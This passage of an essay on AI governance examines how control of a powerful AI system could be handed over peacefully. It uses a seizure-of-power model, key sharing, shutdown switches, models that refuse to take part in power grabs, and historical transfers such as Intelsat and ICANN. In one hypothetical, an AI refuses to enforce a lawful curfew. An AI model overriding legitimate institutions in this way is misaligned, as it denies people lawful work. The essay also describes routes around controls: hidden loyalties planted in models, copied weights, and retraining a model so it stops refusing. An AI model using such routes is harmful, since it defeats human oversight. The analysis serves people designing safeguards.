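Elites may also have reasons to share power with one another. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) presents a model in which elections are the best way for rival elites to share power even when citizens cannot threaten to rebel. This is mildly encouraging if the public can no longer resist but several groups still have power of their own. It doesn't help if one group has the only AI system that matters.

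### A simplified model

The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose someone has just lost a contest for control and has to decide whether to hand it over.

- Office is worth 1 per term, and being out of office is worth nothing.
- p is the loser's chance of winning each later contest.
- d is the discount factor: how much the loser values the next term compared with this one.
- q is the chance that an attempt to seize power permanently would succeed.
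- c is the cost of the attempt, which the loser pays either way.

A loser who leaves gets nothing this term and can then expect p in every later term. Discounted, that adds up to dp/(1 − d). Permanent power from now on is worth 1/(1 − d), so an attempt to seize it is worth q/(1 − d) − c. The loser leaves if

dp/(1 − d) ≥ q/(1 − d) − c

With d = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 2, leaving is worth 4.5 and seizing power is worth 10q − 2, so the loser leaves as long as q is at most 0.65.

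AI could change both probabilities for the worse. It might raise q to 0.95 by replacing soldiers who could refuse to take part. It might also cut p to 0.1, because whoever takes over also gets the AI system and could use it to win every later contest. Leaving power would then be worth 0.9, and seizing it would be worth 7.5.

Now suppose the rules guarantee the loser 0.75 a term while out of office. The loser gets 0.75 this term and an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.775 in each later term. The total is 0.75 + 9 × 0.775, or about 7.7, which is just enough.

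| Situation | p | q | Guarantee per term | Value of leaving | Value of seizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary politics, at the limit | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Powerful AI, no safeguards | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Fair contests only | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Large guarantee only | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Seizure made very difficult | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
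| Moderate change to all three | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

A safeguard has to be extreme to deter a seizure alone, but several moderate ones can deter it together. Using punishment alone would require raising c from 2 to 8.6, more than the value of eight terms in office, and a usurper who expects to succeed may not expect to be punished.

Patience makes seizure more tempting. Multiplying the condition by 1 − d gives dp ≥ q − c(1 − d). As d approaches 1, the cost term approaches zero and the condition becomes p ≥ q. With d = 0.99, the highest tolerable q falls from 0.65 to about 0.52. The usurper incurs the cost once but expects to enjoy the prize forever. A ruler who thought AI would produce medicines that let him live for centuries might reason this way.

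Real people are less calculating. Many leaders leave because they think they should, which the model can treat only as a very high c. Others overestimate q, try to stay, and fail. The model is most useful for comparing safeguards, and it suggests that their timing matters a great deal, since a holder with q = 0.95 has no reason to accept new limits. Earlier on, the same person needs investors, engineers and allies, who may refuse to help without some protection. The holder also doesn't yet know who will end up in control, and Forethought argues that this uncertainty gives even the most powerful leaders good reason to support strong protections.

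### Making it worth leaving

With fixed terms, the loser of one contest can wait for the next, and everyone knows when a handover is due. For an AI system, the rules could require the new operator to publish a message by noon on a given day, signed with a key that works only if the old operator has handed over, so anyone could check. Without such a date, a holder could keep control by small steps, first retaining a copy "for maintenance", then postponing an inspection.

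Handovers also seem to get easier with practice. LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014), which draws on about 3,000 elections since 1788, reports that once a country has changed its government at an election, later incumbents are more likely to lose and to accept the result. This may be partly because stable countries are better at both first and later handovers, so the first may not cause the rest. Still, it is a reason to begin early. Long before any AI system is worth fighting over, a government could require a developer to transfer a modest one to another operator every couple of years. It would then find out which keys, staff and contracts people had overlooked.

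A fixed term won't help much if the new holder uses the system to ensure they win the next contest. Forethought recommends a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests, which would protect p directly. Someone independent would have to check the logs, because opposition parties could hardly tell from outside whether a ministry's AI had helped plan the president's campaign.

Guarantees are meant for a holder who doubts that the next contest will be fair. They might include immunity from prosecution, protection for the holder's family and a permanent income. The 0.75 in the model is how much the holder values life out of office, not a share of the money. Most people would value a safe, free and very rich life at a large fraction of the value of ruling the world. Such a life would cost a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, so the guarantees might be cheap to provide.

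It is hard to make the holder believe a promise of compensation, because a new government has little reason to keep paying people who no longer have any power. The academy's account therefore treats promises to compensate a former elite as no more credible than the elite's own promises. Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, argue that writing the promise into a constitution is not enough either, because the new rulers can declare the document illegitimate. On their account, an old elite leaves voluntarily only if it keeps direct control of some of its income, so that anyone who wanted to take that income would have to start the fight.

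Outgoing regimes often set the terms on which they give up power. Fearon and Francois cite a count in which 39 of 80 transitions to democracy since 1945 took place under constitutions the outgoing regime had written. Myanmar's army reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for itself, enough to block changes to the constitution. It also kept three ministries, including the one that ran local administration. Businesses linked to the generals profited as foreign money arrived. The army allowed an election in 2015, which its opponents won overwhelmingly, but it took power back in a coup in February 2021.

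For an AI developer, the equivalent of those ministries would be its own data centre, which it could use to regain control after handing it over. A better guarantee would be something a successor cannot easily take and the former holder cannot use as a weapon, such as property spread across several foreign countries. The former holder might also keep one part of a divided key, which could help block misuse of the system but could not run it.

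Some people will object to paying anyone to give up power they should never have had. Such payments also reward people for being dangerous, since a holder who could do more harm can demand more. Setting the terms in advance, and cancelling them if the holder resists, would limit that. But overpaying a holder to leave is well worth it if the alternative is permanent rule by someone nobody can remove.

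### Making it harder to stay

A shutdown switch reduces what a usurper can gain, because a stolen system that somebody else can turn off is worth much less. The design matters more than the number of switches. With an ordinary kill switch, the machines run until a signal arrives, so a holder who controls the building may only have to cut a cable to disable it. In Bostrom's proposal, the machines need signed messages to keep running, so cutting the cable would not work. A usurper would have to forge the messages or rebuild the hardware before the last one expired.

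Someone also has to decide how many switch-holders it takes to stop the system. If one is enough, any of them can use the switch for blackmail, and if nearly all must agree, a usurper can prevent a stop by winning over a few. One compromise would let any single holder stop the system for three days but require a majority for a longer stop. A holder who saw a coup beginning could then act immediately, but one who wanted a concession on fishing rights could stop the system for only three days.

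Shared off switches fail if people depend too heavily on the system. If it runs the hospitals, the power grid and the air defences, a usurper can reasonably expect nobody will dare turn it off. The switches therefore need backups, such as older or less capable systems that can keep essential services going for a few weeks. The switches also can't stop a copy that is running somewhere else.

A developer can encrypt the model weights and divide the key among several holders, which is meant to stop anyone from running a copy of the model alone. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) gives the example of 11 scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution, called a (k, n) threshold scheme, gives each person a single number instead. Any k of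 the n holders can combine their numbers to recover the secret, while k − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

The method works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it together.

1. Choose a random slope, say 3, and write f(x) = 5 + 3x. The secret is the value at x = 0.
2. Do all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.
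3. Give f(1) = 8 to the developer, f(2) = 11, which becomes 0, to the government, and f(3) = 14, which becomes 3, to a court.
4. To recover the secret, two holders work out the line. The developer and the government find a slope of 0 − 8 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so f(0) = 8 − 3 = 5.

The government and the court get the same answer. Their slope is 3 − 0 = 3, so the secret is 0 − 2 × 3 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. The developer and the court are two steps apart, so their slope is (3 − 8)/2. Modulo 11, −5 is 6, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is 8 − 3 = 5. Alone, the developer knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. There is one such line for every possible secret from 0 to 10, so the developer learns nothing about the secret. Real schemes use enormous numbers, and curves instead of lines when more than two holders have to agree.

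A group can choose k and n so that a majority can act and a sizeable minority can block it, as in MacAskill's plan for six of nine founders to unlock the weights. Important holders can receive more than one share. The scheme also suits transfers of control, because the group can issue new shares without changing the secret. With f(x) = 5 + 7x, for example, the secret is still 5, but the three shares become 1, 8 and 4. A former government's old share is then useless with any new one, but two former holders who kept their old shares could still recover the secret. Shamir notes that a departing holder's share is gone only when even that person can no longer access it. A careful transfer would therefore encrypt the weights again under a new key and destroy every copy that the old key could open.

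The larger problem is that divided keys protect a system much better in storage than in use. In Shamir's example, a company's cheque-signing device rebuilds the key from three executives' cards, signs, and then destroys the key. An AI system has to run for months after the key-holders unlock its weights, and during that time an operator may be able to copy them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that building large models takes so many teams that many people end up with access to the weights. An operator could also use the system to train a successor, whose weights the key-holders have never had.

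Cryptographers have a partial answer, which is to compute on data without decrypting it. *HE-OFT* (2026) describes a way for several parties to adapt an AI model together without any of them ever assembling the whole key. Anyone can compute on the encrypted data, but decrypting a result requires a quorum of the parties. If developers could run a large model this way, the key-holders could approve its answers without releasing the weights. *HE-OFT* reports measurements only for a setup in which every party must agree, which would give each of them a veto.

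Running a model under encryption would also be very slow. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took 43 seconds to process a prompt and produce the first word with Llama3-8B, a small open model. Without compression, the model would have taken up 112 terabytes of memory, and the best models are far larger. The method also encrypts only the user's question and leaves the weights readable on the server, so it protects the user but doesn't restrain the operator. For now, key-holders would have to rely on guarded buildings, inspectors, and rules that cover the chips and training runs as well as the weights. A key to the chips would at least apply to a successor model too.

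### Systems that refuse

A holder could obey every rule about keys and still stay in charge. For example, a departing president could hand over the government's AI system on the correct day after secretly making it loyal to himself. To guard against this, the new holder should have auditors examine the system before accepting it. Forethought recommends inspecting the training data and training code as well as the model, since a loyalty that is hard to detect in the finished model may have left traces in the data or code. The auditors would need records from before the election, because a president who loses has several weeks to remove evidence before leaving office.

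AI systems might also make a seizure of power harder by refusing to take part, as soldiers sometimes have. There are two main ideas about what they should refuse.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies largely on Claude's judgement. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that a seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by fair methods, whether elections, courts or the press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. Helping someone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions. Claude should also support checks and balances even where the law does not require them.

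In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the person they work for orders it. They worry about an "AI henchman" that is perfectly loyal to its employer and has no regard for the law. Their standard has a democratic advantage over Claude's constitution, because legislatures write laws in public and courts interpret them, whereas Anthropic wrote the constitution.

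A system trained only to follow the law and one trained on Claude's constitution should both refuse to falsify an election result. They differ when an action is lawful but dangerous. In one of Forethought's scenarios, managers train an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction, and they reject further ethical limits because those would hurt productivity. The AI could then lawfully obey an order to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. A system trained on Claude's constitution should refuse. A legislature under pressure might also vote to let a president rule by decree, and a system that only followed the law would help him do so unless a court stepped in.

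A system that relies on its own judgement might also refuse legitimate orders. Suppose an elected government imposes a curfew during an epidemic, with the approval of parliament and the courts. The system might judge the curfew to be a power grab and refuse to help enforce it, although nobody elected it to overrule those institutions. It seems sensible for the system to follow the law by default, but to refuse a short list of things even if they become legal, such as helping to cancel elections or installing secret loyalties. Legislatures could debate and adopt that list, which would partly answer the objection to a company writing it.

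Neither approach restrains someone who can retrain the system. Claude's constitution rightly tells it not to resist retraining or shutdown, since a model with mistaken values should not be able to protect them. But an executive whose request the model refuses could retrain it and ask again. Refusal is therefore much more valuable when no one can order retraining alone. If changing the model specification required approval from the developer, a regulator and an outside trustee, the executive would have to explain to the regulator and the trustee why the model should stop refusing. An executive could also get around a refusal by using a copy of the model without safeguards, so Forethought wants security strong enough to keep out a company's own senior executives.

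Copies of a model also tend to behave alike. In a human army, some soldiers will refuse a terrible order, and not knowing how many deters leaders from giving one. If every military robot runs the same model, one way around its safeguards could work on all of them. Forethought suggests that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. That limit would have to be low, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough.

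### When two people claim to be in charge

Telling an AI system to obey the lawful president is not enough when two people claim the office. Suppose an election comes down to a few thousand votes in one state, and different officials there certify different winners. Both candidates order the government's AI system to secure the capital against the other. A system designed to follow the law has to decide what the law is while lawyers disagree, perhaps in good faith. The problem is worse for a system that relies on its own judgement of legitimacy, because it would in effect be choosing the president.

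Companies can have the same problem. Claude's constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights or is training it without authorization, it should stop helping and become passive, without deceiving or sabotaging anyone. That is a good response to theft, but it is less clear what Claude should do if a dismissed chief executive said the board's vote was invalid and half the directors agreed.

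The simplest rule is for the system to keep obeying whoever was in charge before the dispute. In the model, this raises q for every incumbent, who can keep the system merely by claiming fraud. Obeying a named court would give a clear answer, but it would make the judges an obvious target for bribes and threats, and a leader with several years in office might have appointed most of them. Shutting down completely would be fair to both claimants, but it would endanger people in any hospital that relied on the system, and either side could cause a shutdown by inventing a dispute.

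In many countries, the old government stays on as a caretaker until a new one takes over, keeping services running but making no major decisions. An AI system could have a similar caretaker mode for when control is disputed. It would go on scheduling operations and balancing the electricity grid under the last undisputed version of its specification, but would refuse both claimants' orders about police deployments, surveillance, propaganda, new training runs and changes to its own instructions. An incumbent who falsely claimed fraud would then lose the use of the system, and so would have much less reason to make the claim.

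If the system decided for itself that a dispute had begun, someone could trick it with forged news reports, so a formal notice from one of a few named institutions would be a safer trigger. Defence is harder to write rules for, because the system should presumably keep shooting down foreign missiles, but an incumbent might describe protesters as foreign agents and demand protection from them. The rules would have to define defence narrowly, perhaps by limiting the caretaker system to stopping attacks from outside the country's borders.

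Somebody also has to end the caretaker period. A court could rule, and a quorum of key-holders could then unlock full control for the person the court recognised. If the court couldn't sit, or the key-holders thought somebody had captured it, they could refuse, and the system would stay in caretaker mode until they agreed to unlock it. That might last for months, which would frustrate a rightful winner. The key-holders would have to be people neither claimant could dismiss, and they should be chosen before anyone knows which claimant they will favour.

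## How other contested powers changed hands

Nobody has yet had to hand over an AI system powerful enough to rule with, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of power. Since 1945, holders have peacefully given up control of the American atomic programme, a global satellite network, the internet's naming system and the setting of interest rates. A 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under the United Nations failed, and that case most resembles a race between countries to build AGI.

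### From the Army to a civilian commission

In 1945 the US Army ran the whole American atomic programme. It helped draft the May-Johnson bill, which would have kept soldiers closely involved. Most of the scientists who had built the bomb opposed the bill. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016), the physicist Enrico Fermi warned that they could not work for the government unless research was free. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, unintentionally helped the bill's opponents. He refused to give Congress secret information about the bomb, which showed legislators what military control might be like, according to Arms Control Today's *Civilian Control Of Nuclear Weapons*.

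Congress preferred a bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the atomic programme to a five-member Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed the members with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. After a short initial period, they served staggered five-year terms. The commission became the sole owner of all material that could fuel a bomb, and had to pay anyone who already owned some. It could make bombs only with the president's consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

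The Army kept some influence. Groves persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to add a committee of officers, whom the commission had to consult on military matters. If the officers objected to a decision, they could appeal through the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy to the president, whose decision was final.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Initial Report of the Commission* (1947) describes a careful handover from the Army. The commissioners held their first formal meeting on 13 November 1946 and spent two weeks visiting laboratories and factories while the Army still ran them. At midnight on 31 December they took over an organisation with more than 5,000 employees and another 50,000 people working for its contractors. They told the staff to carry on as before, kept the Army's security measures, and made the colonel who had been district engineer their acting deputy general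 manager. The Army could ask to keep particular items, and the National Archives' *Executive Order 9816* (1946) left any disagreement to the president.

The Army accepted the transfer mainly because it already took orders from the president and Congress. The Secretary of War even pressed for an early date so he could release his soldiers. The Army also had less to give up than the public imagined. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, says that in 1947 the country had fissile material for 13 bombs, none ready to use. An atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken weeks to prepare.

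Civilians had more trouble keeping custody of the bombs than getting it. In July 1948 the military asked Truman for custody, arguing that its crews needed to be familiar with the weapons. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, answered that the bomb was not simply another weapon. According to a record held by the National Security Archive, Truman said that using the bomb was his responsibility and that he proposed to keep it that way. But three years later he sent nine complete bombs to Guam under military control without consulting the commission.

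In 1953 the commission held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs. By 1961 there were about 18,000, and the military held 90% of them. Wellerstein finds no single decision behind the change. Presidents first released casings for training, then a few bombs for overseas bases, then the nuclear cores to match the casings. Each request was reasonable if war might come at short notice. Later commissioners also resisted less than Lilienthal had. An official paper from the Kennedy years, which Belk passed to the White House in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, puts the end of any concerted resistance in the spring of 1956.

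Bomb design also affected who controlled nuclear weapons. Early bombs had a removable core, which civilians could keep in a separate building, but engineers later sealed the core inside. Wellerstein points out that engineers could have kept the parts separate if civilian custody had been the priority. In the 1960s the Kennedy administration began fitting bombs with coded locks, which gave the president some assurance that officers could not use a weapon they already held. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, in The President and the Bomb, draws the same distinction between custody and use. For AI, this distinction suggests that a ministry could safely hold a system's weights if the chips would run them only with a code held by someone else, but engineers would have to design the chips that way before the ministry came to depend on the system.

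An AI handover would be harder than the Army's transfer of atomic bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission in two ways. The commission could count the bombs and know that the Army no longer had them, whereas a developer could deliver model weights and keep a copy. The Army also could hardly have used the bombs to sway Congress, while a developer might use its AI system to plan its resistance, lobby legislators and find out what they intended to do.

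### The plan to put the atom under the United Nations

Early in 1946, before he joined the commission, Lilienthal worked on a much larger transfer of control. Only the United States had the bomb, and many of the people who had built it expected an arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the proposals for international control. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. By March 1946, a committee under Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, had a detailed plan.

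The Acheson-Lilienthal report assumed that inspection alone would not work. A country that ran its own uranium mines and refineries for peaceful purposes would always be close to making a bomb, and inspectors might not notice when it started. The report therefore proposed that a UN agency own the mines and do all the dangerous work, leaving countries with power stations and harmless research. The agency would spread its plants among many countries so that, if it collapsed, no country would be left with all of them. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

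Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had changed the plan in ways that made Soviet agreement less likely, and five days later Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union with a plan that Washington could not accept. The two governments disagreed about three things.

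On inspection, Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources. That would have shown the Americans where Soviet uranium and factories were, which could be used to plan an air attack. Gromyko proposed a committee to make sure countries obeyed the ban, but would have left each country to punish violations under its own laws.

The American and Soviet plans for controlling atomic weapons each required the other side to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would disclose its secrets while the United States still had its bombs, and the Americans could stop halfway having lost very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Under Gromyko's plan, all countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, so in practice the Americans would disarm before they knew much about the Soviet programme.

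Baruch wanted to stop the Security Council's permanent members from vetoing punishment for atomic violations, and promised that punishment would be "immediate, swift, and sure". Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, and a country doesn't need the UN's permission to threaten that. Baruch nevertheless made the veto the main issue.

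In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. The United States and the Soviet Union had continued their weapons programmes throughout the negotiations. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet Union was doing much the same while trying to learn about the American project.

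Vannevar Bush, the US government's chief science administrator, had proposed a different sequence in November 1945. Countries would share basic science first, then gradually open their mines and factories to inspectors, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses at the end. A State Department version let the stages overlap. Both were fairer than Baruch's order, but Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan's failure had so many causes that fixing the sequence alone would not have saved it. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and had opposing interests around the world. Moscow also had little reason to accept unequal terms for a technology it would soon have anyway. Bush and a colleague had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American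 test.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences that make AI look even harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies own most AI, and it already has great commercial value. Training runs are harder to detect than nuclear tests. A country with enough bombs to retaliate after any attack gains little from having more, but better AI has no obvious point at which it stops being useful. Hiroshima had also shown everyone what the bomb could do. Other differences made nuclear weapons harder to control. The great powers of 1946 knew less about one another than today's do, and they had just begun a worldwide contest between incompatible economic systems.

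Campaigners draw different lessons from the failure. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and calls for AI agreements that make it easier to do so. It also notes that the two rivals later limited some of their weapons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that one powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted controls, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material without owning the mines or the bombs. A comparable body for AI could inspect large data centres without taking over the companies, though it could not stop a country willing to expel it.

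### Intelsat's shrinking American majority

Less than twenty years later, the United States did share control of another important technology, satellite communications, through an organisation called Intelsat, and this time it kept its promise to give up its majority. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells the history of Intelsat, on which MacAskill modelled his AGI coalition.

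The Americans could have built the network alone. They led in communications satellites, and Comsat, the company Congress created in 1962 to build the network, easily raised $200 million from investors. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. But the US government wanted to impress developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a network on them would have undermined that goal. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

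The interim agreement of 1964 was quick to negotiate and very favourable to the United States. Each country's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system, and since Americans made the most international calls, the United States started with 60.1%. A cap on newcomers' votes ensured that the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Comsat also managed the system day to day.

The voting rules gave the allies modest protection. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European government had to agree. If the members were deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not block it forever if the other three allies supported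 it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

In return for these terms, the United States had promised to negotiate permanent ones. Talks began in 1969 and nearly stalled over competing proposals before Japan and Australia offered a compromise. The new agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system, and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979. The United States wanted to keep the ban on separate regional systems but had to accept a procedure for setting them up.

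The United States probably accepted losing its majority in Intelsat because it had already got most of what it wanted. The network had reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. With 40% of the votes, the United States was still by far the largest member, and it had expected less favourable terms from the start. Its armed forces had their own satellites, so losing the majority did not threaten American security. Later, regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and the end of the Cold War removed Washington's original motive. By the time members privatised Intelsat in 2001, control of the network mattered much less.

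Forethought admits that AGI would have higher stakes and more military uses, but argues that the United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. That is true of chipmaking equipment today. But satellites never reduced the need for foreign ground stations, so the allies still had something to bargain with in 1971, and they might not once AGI exists. The slow talks would also be a bad precedent, because the American majority lasted nearly nine years, a very long time during an intelligence explosion.

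### The internet's naming system

For years the US Commerce Department had the final say over the root zone, the master list of the internet's top-level domains, such as .com, .uk and .ir. Computers use this list to find out where to look up a web address. From 1998 a California nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), managed the list under a government contract, and the department had to authorise every change. In principle it could have refused to let another country update its own domain.

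China, Russia and several other governments disliked this and wanted a body connected to the United Nations to take over. Their case grew stronger in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance online. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role if the people who ran and used the system could agree on a replacement. The proposal had to:

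1. support the existing practice of making decisions jointly among engineers, companies, civil groups and governments;
2. keep the naming system secure and stable;
3. meet the needs of the organisations that depended on it;
4. keep the internet open.

The department added that it would not accept a plan that handed its role to a government or a group of governments.

Many participants feared that ICANN's board would answer to nobody once the contract ended, and they used the period before the transfer to demand more power over it. An early draft would have made the community ICANN's sole legal member, with broad rights under California law. The board objected, and the two sides settled on a narrower arrangement that still let the community appoint and remove directors. The five groups that share this power represent the bodies that distribute internet addresses, the managers of national domains,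 the organisations concerned with domains such as .com, ordinary users, and governments. If at least four of them agree and no more than one objects, they can dismiss the whole board. They can also reject ICANN's budget and bylaw changes, and go to court if the board ignores them.

The work took longer than expected, so the department extended the contract by a year. Senator Ted Cruz warned that the transfer would help authoritarian governments censor the internet, and four states sued to stop it. On 30 September 2016, a federal judge in Texas refused to block the transfer, and the contract lapsed that night. ICANN's staff went on doing the same work, so users noticed no change.

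The American government gave up less than Cruz suggested. Officials described its approval of changes as largely clerical, ICANN remained a California corporation subject to American courts, and the government kept .gov and .mil. It had said since 1998 that its role would be temporary, and keeping that role would have helped the countries that wanted a UN takeover.

The ICANN community asked for the power to remove the board while the US government still had to approve the transfer, and would probably have got much less afterwards. Members of the public who want a right to dismiss the directors of an AI company should likewise ask before the company receives a licence or a large government contract. But the internet's naming system works only because thousands of network operators choose to use the same list, and they could switch to another if ICANN abused its position badly enough. Someone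 with the weights of a powerful AI system and enough chips can use it without that kind of widespread agreement.

### Central banks

Governments gave up control of interest rates because they benefited from doing so. A minister who sets the rate will be tempted to cut it before an election, when cheaper loans make voters feel richer, even though prices will rise later. Workers and lenders know this, so they ask for higher wages and higher interest in advance. The minister can promise not to cut the rate for votes, but that promise isn't worth much if the minister can break it. Handing the decision to officials who do not face election makes the promise more credible.

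Gordon Brown, Britain's new finance minister, announced on 6 May 1997 that the Bank of England would set interest rates. A nine-member committee now sets them by majority vote, and its members serve fixed terms. But the government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. The Treasury can also take back the power to set rates in extreme circumstances, but its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. The arrangement rests on an ordinary statute, so Parliament can change any part of it.

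Parliament has used that power over the Bank's other work. Brown also moved bank supervision to another regulator, which upset the governor so much that he considered resigning. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament gave most of it back to the Bank. The Bank accepted both decisions, and no one doubted who was in charge.

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, sets strict tests for when a democracy may delegate in this way. Legislators should be able to state the goal clearly and monitor progress towards it. The public should broadly agree on that goal, and it should be one on which the government has trouble keeping its own promises. The agency should not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses. Tucker also wants legislators to decide in advance what an agency may do in an emergency.

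Tucker's last point came from experience. Between 2009 and 2021 the Bank of England bought £895 billion of bonds to support the economy. The purchases raised the value of homes and shares, which helped their owners more than other people. So even a narrow mandate can grow in a crisis to include decisions that he would rather leave to politicians.

Under Tucker's tests, an independent body could decide whether a model exceeds a limit on dangerous abilities, provided that legislators had defined the limit. It could not decide how to divide the profits from AI or which countries may have a model. Controlling the whole system would require both kinds of decision, so Tucker's argument supports delegating parts of the job but not creating a central bank for AGI.

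The evidence that central bank independence works is also weaker than its popularity suggests. In the 1990s economists found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Adam Posen, who later sat on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, objected that strong opposition to inflation within a country might explain both the bank's independence and the stable prices. Fixed terms don't guarantee that central bankers keep their jobs, either. In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, and she had to go to court to keep her seat.

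The clearest difference between a central bank and the holder of a powerful AI system is that the bank cannot use its power to keep that power. Raising interest rates would not stop Parliament from repealing the Bank of England's independence.

### What the five cases have in common

| Power | Who gave it up, and to whom | Why the holder agreed | What the holder kept | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
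| American atomic programme, 1946 | The Army, to five commissioners | It was already under civilian command | A right to be consulted and to appeal | Nobody can copy a bomb as easily as model weights |
| International control of the atom, 1946 | Nobody | It did not | Its bombs | Companies own most AI, and training is harder to detect |
| Intelsat, 1973 | The United States, to the other members | It had promised to, and had achieved its aims | Up to 40% of the votes | Satellites did not make allies unnecessary |
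| Internet naming system, 2016 | The Commerce Department, to ICANN and its community | Keeping the role strengthened its opponents | American courts' authority over ICANN | Network operators can switch to another list |
| British interest rates, 1997 | Ministers, to a committee | It made their promises credible | The inflation target and an emergency override | Interest rates cannot keep a central bank in office |

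In all four successful transfers, the old holder kept something of value, but never enough to run the system alone. The Army's engineers, Comsat's managers, ICANN's staff and the Bank's economists also kept working through the change, so nobody could plausibly say that a handover would cause a breakdown. This is a reason to let an AI system's new holder have its engineers work alongside the old ones for some months before it takes control.

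Setting a fixed date helped some transfers, even when the parties didn't meet it exactly. The US government extended ICANN's contract, and Intelsat's members took years to agree on permanent terms. In both cases, a public commitment made it awkward to abandon the transfer.

In each successful case, the holder needed people who could refuse to cooperate. The American atomic programme needed scientists, Intelsat needed foreign governments, the naming system needed network operators, and British ministers needed lenders. By contrast, the United States did not need Soviet help to keep its bombs in 1946. This pattern fits the claim that power has usually been shared because rulers depended on other people, and it gives a reason to arrange transfers of control over AI before the holders become self-sufficient.

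Five cases are too few to establish any of this, however. If every feature were equally likely to be present or absent in each case, one feature in 32 would be present in all four successes and absent from the single failure by luck alone. Anyone who considered 64 features would expect to find two that matched this pattern by chance. Zaidi and Dafoe treat even their own detailed history as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend studying how people made decisions along the way and giving less weight to the outcome.

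The sample is also far from random. Four of the cases involved the US government and the other was British, so the successes may be better evidence about stable democracies than about transfers. Well-organised handovers also leave good records and attract historians. Whether a transfer looks successful depends on when it is judged. The atomic transfer looked like a triumph for civilian control in 1947, but much less so in 1961, when the military held nine tenths of the bombs.

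None of the four successful transfers involved a power that would have let its holder dominate everyone else permanently, so they are a poor basis for predicting that the holder of a superintelligence would obey the same rules. The rules are still worth copying, such as the appeal to the president or the community's right to dismiss a board.

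## Why people fall back on government, and what could persuade them otherwise

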